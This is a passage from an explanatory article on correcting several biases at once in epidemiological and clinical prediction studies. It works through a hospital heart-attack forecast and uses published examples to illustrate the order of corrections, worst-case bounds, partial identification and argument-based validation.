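| 40% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| 60% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 25.1% |

If all values within the two ranges are equally likely, half of the corrected estimates are below 20%, and 95% are between 16.8% and 23.9%, or 1,680 to 2,390 heart attacks in a population of 10,000. Changing one quantity at a time from the centre of the table would give only estimates between 17.8% and 22.9%, so the hospital would think its forecast was more certain than it is.

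Analysing only one bias can give false reassurance. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* re-examined a study that linked coffee to cancer, and the link persisted under different assumptions about selection bias. But no later study had replicated it. The paper suggests that several biases may have affected the original result, although it could also have been due to chance.

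The weakest part of the method is usually the choice of ranges. Where there is no good evidence, *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes that experts fill in a checklist of study features that could cause bias, then mark a plausible range for each bias on a scale. The data cannot show whether the experts are right. If doctors in the hospital example missed 50% of heart attacks, the true average risk would be 32% with an even mix of high- and low-risk people. That is outside every range the analysis produced, and taking more draws from the same ranges would not correct the error.

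### The order of corrections

When errors arose one after another, analysts normally correct them in reverse order. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) compares the errors to layers that have to be peeled off.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a heart attack and doctors diagnose 160 of them. To save money, researchers then build a dataset of 244 records from all 160 diagnosed people and a tenth of the other 840. The missed diagnoses caused label errors before the selection took place, so the researchers should correct for the selection first.

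| Order of corrections | After the first correction | After the second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, then labels | 160 diagnoses in 1,000 people, or 16% | 20% |
| Labels, then selection | 200 heart attacks in 244 records, or 82% | 31% |

In the second row, the researchers divide 160 by 0.8 to add back 40 missed patients, but only about 4 of those 40 are in the dataset. They then count each of the remaining 44 people ten times, which gives 200 heart attacks among 640 people.

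Analysts do not always know the order in which to correct the threats. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software, recommends trying different orders when in doubt. Analysts can also correct everything simultaneously, as Wijesuriya and colleagues do. In the breastfeeding study, they used the recorded data to generate plausible values for each child's true feeding, true asthma and exposure to the unmeasured risk factor. They then weighted the children to represent the whole population and estimated the effect of breastfeeding. But this approach requires six separate statistical models, each of which needs assumptions from outside the data.

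### How much the joint analysis helped

Wijesuriya and colleagues compared joint and single corrections on 1,000 simulated datasets modelled on the breastfeeding study. In the simulation, breastfeeding roughly halved the risk of asthma, with a true risk ratio of 0.51. The table shows their average results as risk ratios, converted from the logarithms they report.

| Faults corrected | Estimated risk ratio |
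|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Unmeasured risk factor | 0.73 |
| Errors in reported breastfeeding | 0.76 |
| Errors in reported asthma | 13.5 |
| Missing outcomes | 0.73 |
| Families who did not understand English left out | 0.71 |
| All of them | 0.50 |

Only the joint correction came close to the truth. Four of the single corrections made almost no difference, and correcting only the asthma reports made breastfeeding look extremely dangerous.

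That last result may come from an error in the simulation's settings. According to the paper, parents correctly report 83% of asthma cases and correctly report no asthma for 90% of other children, so the odds of a parent reporting asthma should be about 44 times as high if the child has it. The published odds ratio is 0.54, which would make parents less likely to report asthma when the child has it. Similarly, the published odds ratio for breastfeeding reports is 1.7, but the stated accuracy implies about 47. If the simulation used the published values, the simulated reports were far less accurate than real ones, and the 13.5 is a poor guide to what a single correction does in practice.

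The joint correction also used the right values for every error, which no real analyst knows. In the real breastfeeding study, where the researchers had to rely on earlier research and expert opinion, the joint and single corrections gave only slightly different answers.

### Worst cases for several biases

An evaluator who is unwilling to choose a distribution for each error can calculate a worst case instead. Smith and colleagues do this for risk ratios. One of their examples is a study in Zimbabwe of wasting, or very low weight for length. At age two, children infected with HIV before birth had about 6.75 times the risk of wasting that unexposed children had (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 16.31).

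Two biases could have inflated this figure. Families without enough food may have been more likely to join the study, and the infected children's families may have differed in other ways that affect wasting. For each bias, the evaluator supplies two numbers. One, *a*, is how many times the hidden factor could multiply the risk of wasting. The other, *b*, is how many times more common the factor could be in one of the groups being compared. The bias can inflate the risk ratio by at most

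*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

| Bias | *a* | *b* | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined the study | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Family differences | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.51 |
| Both | | | 2.27 |

Dividing 6.75 by 2.27 gives a risk ratio of about 3, and the lower end of the confidence interval falls to 1.23. At these assumed strengths, the two biases cannot fully explain the link between HIV and wasting.

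The evaluator can also calculate how strong the biases would have to be to explain the entire finding. If all four numbers were equal, each would have to be 4.64. If family differences were the only bias, both of its numbers would have to be about 13 by the same formula. Someone who checked only that bias would therefore think the finding much more secure than it is.

The calculation is quick, and Smith and colleagues provide free software for it. But it treats the biases as if they all push in the same direction and ignores errors that cancel out, so it would greatly overstate the uncertainty in the hospital's forecast. It works for ratios, but extending it to differences between risks would take further work.

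### Ranges for a predicted risk

For a predictive model, the evaluator can calculate a range for a patient's risk. Coston and colleagues mention this option for cases of unmeasured confounding. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if the data limit it to a range but not to a single value.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors enrolled 40 of them in the care programme, and 12 of the other 60 later had a recorded heart attack. The hospital wants to know what the average risk of a heart attack would have been if none of the 100 had been enrolled.

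| Assumptions | Range for the risk |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses are correct; the enrolled patients' risk outside could be anything | 12% to 52% |
| Diagnoses are correct; the enrolled patients' risk outside is between half and twice that of the others | 16% to 28% |
| The same limits on the enrolled patients' risk, but doctors miss 20% to 40% of heart attacks | 20% to 47% |

If the hospital enrols everyone with a risk above 10%, all three ranges lead to the same decision. If the threshold is 30%, the second range means leaving these patients out, while the third is consistent with either decision. A hospital that dealt only with the missing information about enrolled patients would have rejected these patients with unjustified certainty.

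Without the limit of "between half and twice", the range may be too wide to be useful, but if the limit is too strict, the range may exclude the truth.

### Turning the evidence into an argument

The results of these tests still have to support a conclusion. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed that anyone who wants to use a test score should argue for that use by stating what they want to conclude from the score, listing the assumptions that the conclusion requires, and examining the evidence for each one.

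The hospital's claim might be that its model can choose the patients who should join the care programme. With invented evidence, the argument could look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected labels reflect real heart attacks | Cardiologists re-examined 300 patients and found that doctors had missed 20% of attacks | Whether the miss rate differs between women and men |
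| The training data represent future patients | Weighting made the sample match the population in age and frailty | Whether doctors chose patients for reasons they did not record |
| The patients at highest risk benefit most from the programme | None | The programme's effect on different kinds of patient |

The claim needs all three assumptions, so strong evidence for the first cannot make up for having none for the third. The hospital could still defend a narrower claim, for example, that the model ranks patients by their risk of a heart attack. The last column makes false confidence less likely because anyone who reads about the label correction also sees what it left out.

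Writing the argument takes little work once the tests are finished, but the author may want the model to pass, so it can help to have an outsider look for counterarguments. An independent check of the final predictions is even better, because it can reveal an error that nobody has identified. If the model predicts 100 heart attacks in a random sample of patients and detailed examinations find 150, something is wrong even if every assumption in the table looked sound. Close agreement is less conclusive, since two errors may have cancelled out.

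### A short procedure

An evaluator who has only a few days can concentrate on the errors most likely to change a decision:

1. Write down the claim, the decision that depends on it and the result that would change the decision.
2. Ask the people who collect the data and use the predictions how the records differ from an ideal trial.
3. Estimate the direction and plausible size of each error, in the same units as the claim.
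4. Add up the small errors. If they could not change the decision even together, set them aside but list them in the report.
5. Vary the two or three largest errors together across their plausible ranges.
6. If the decision stays the same throughout, report the range and the remaining assumptions. If it doesn't, collect more data or don't use the model for that decision.

For the hospital's uncorrected forecast of 20%, step 3 might give these estimates:

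| Fault | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | Lowers it by 2.2 to 8.6 points |
| Too many high-risk people in the sample | Raises it by 2.4 to 5.6 points |
| False diagnoses | Raises it by up to 0.2 points |
| A new definition of a heart attack | Raises or lowers it by up to 0.5 points |

The two largest errors have opposite signs, so correcting only one would be risky. Varying both together gives a range from 16.0% to 25.1%, as in the earlier table. If the hospital serves 10,000 people and has enough staff for 2,600 heart attacks, its plan is adequate across that range, even allowing for the two small errors.

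If the hospital has enough staff for only 2,200, it needs better data. Smith and colleagues point out that reducing one bias may not be worth the money if a large one will remain, so the hospital should compare its options first. If it learned that doctors miss exactly 20% of heart attacks, the range would shrink to between 18% and 22%. If it learned that exactly half the population is high-risk, the range would be 17.8% to 22.9%, so measuring the miss rate is slightly more useful. Cardiologists would have to examine a random sample that includes people with no diagnosis, and they might also find a problem that was not on the list.
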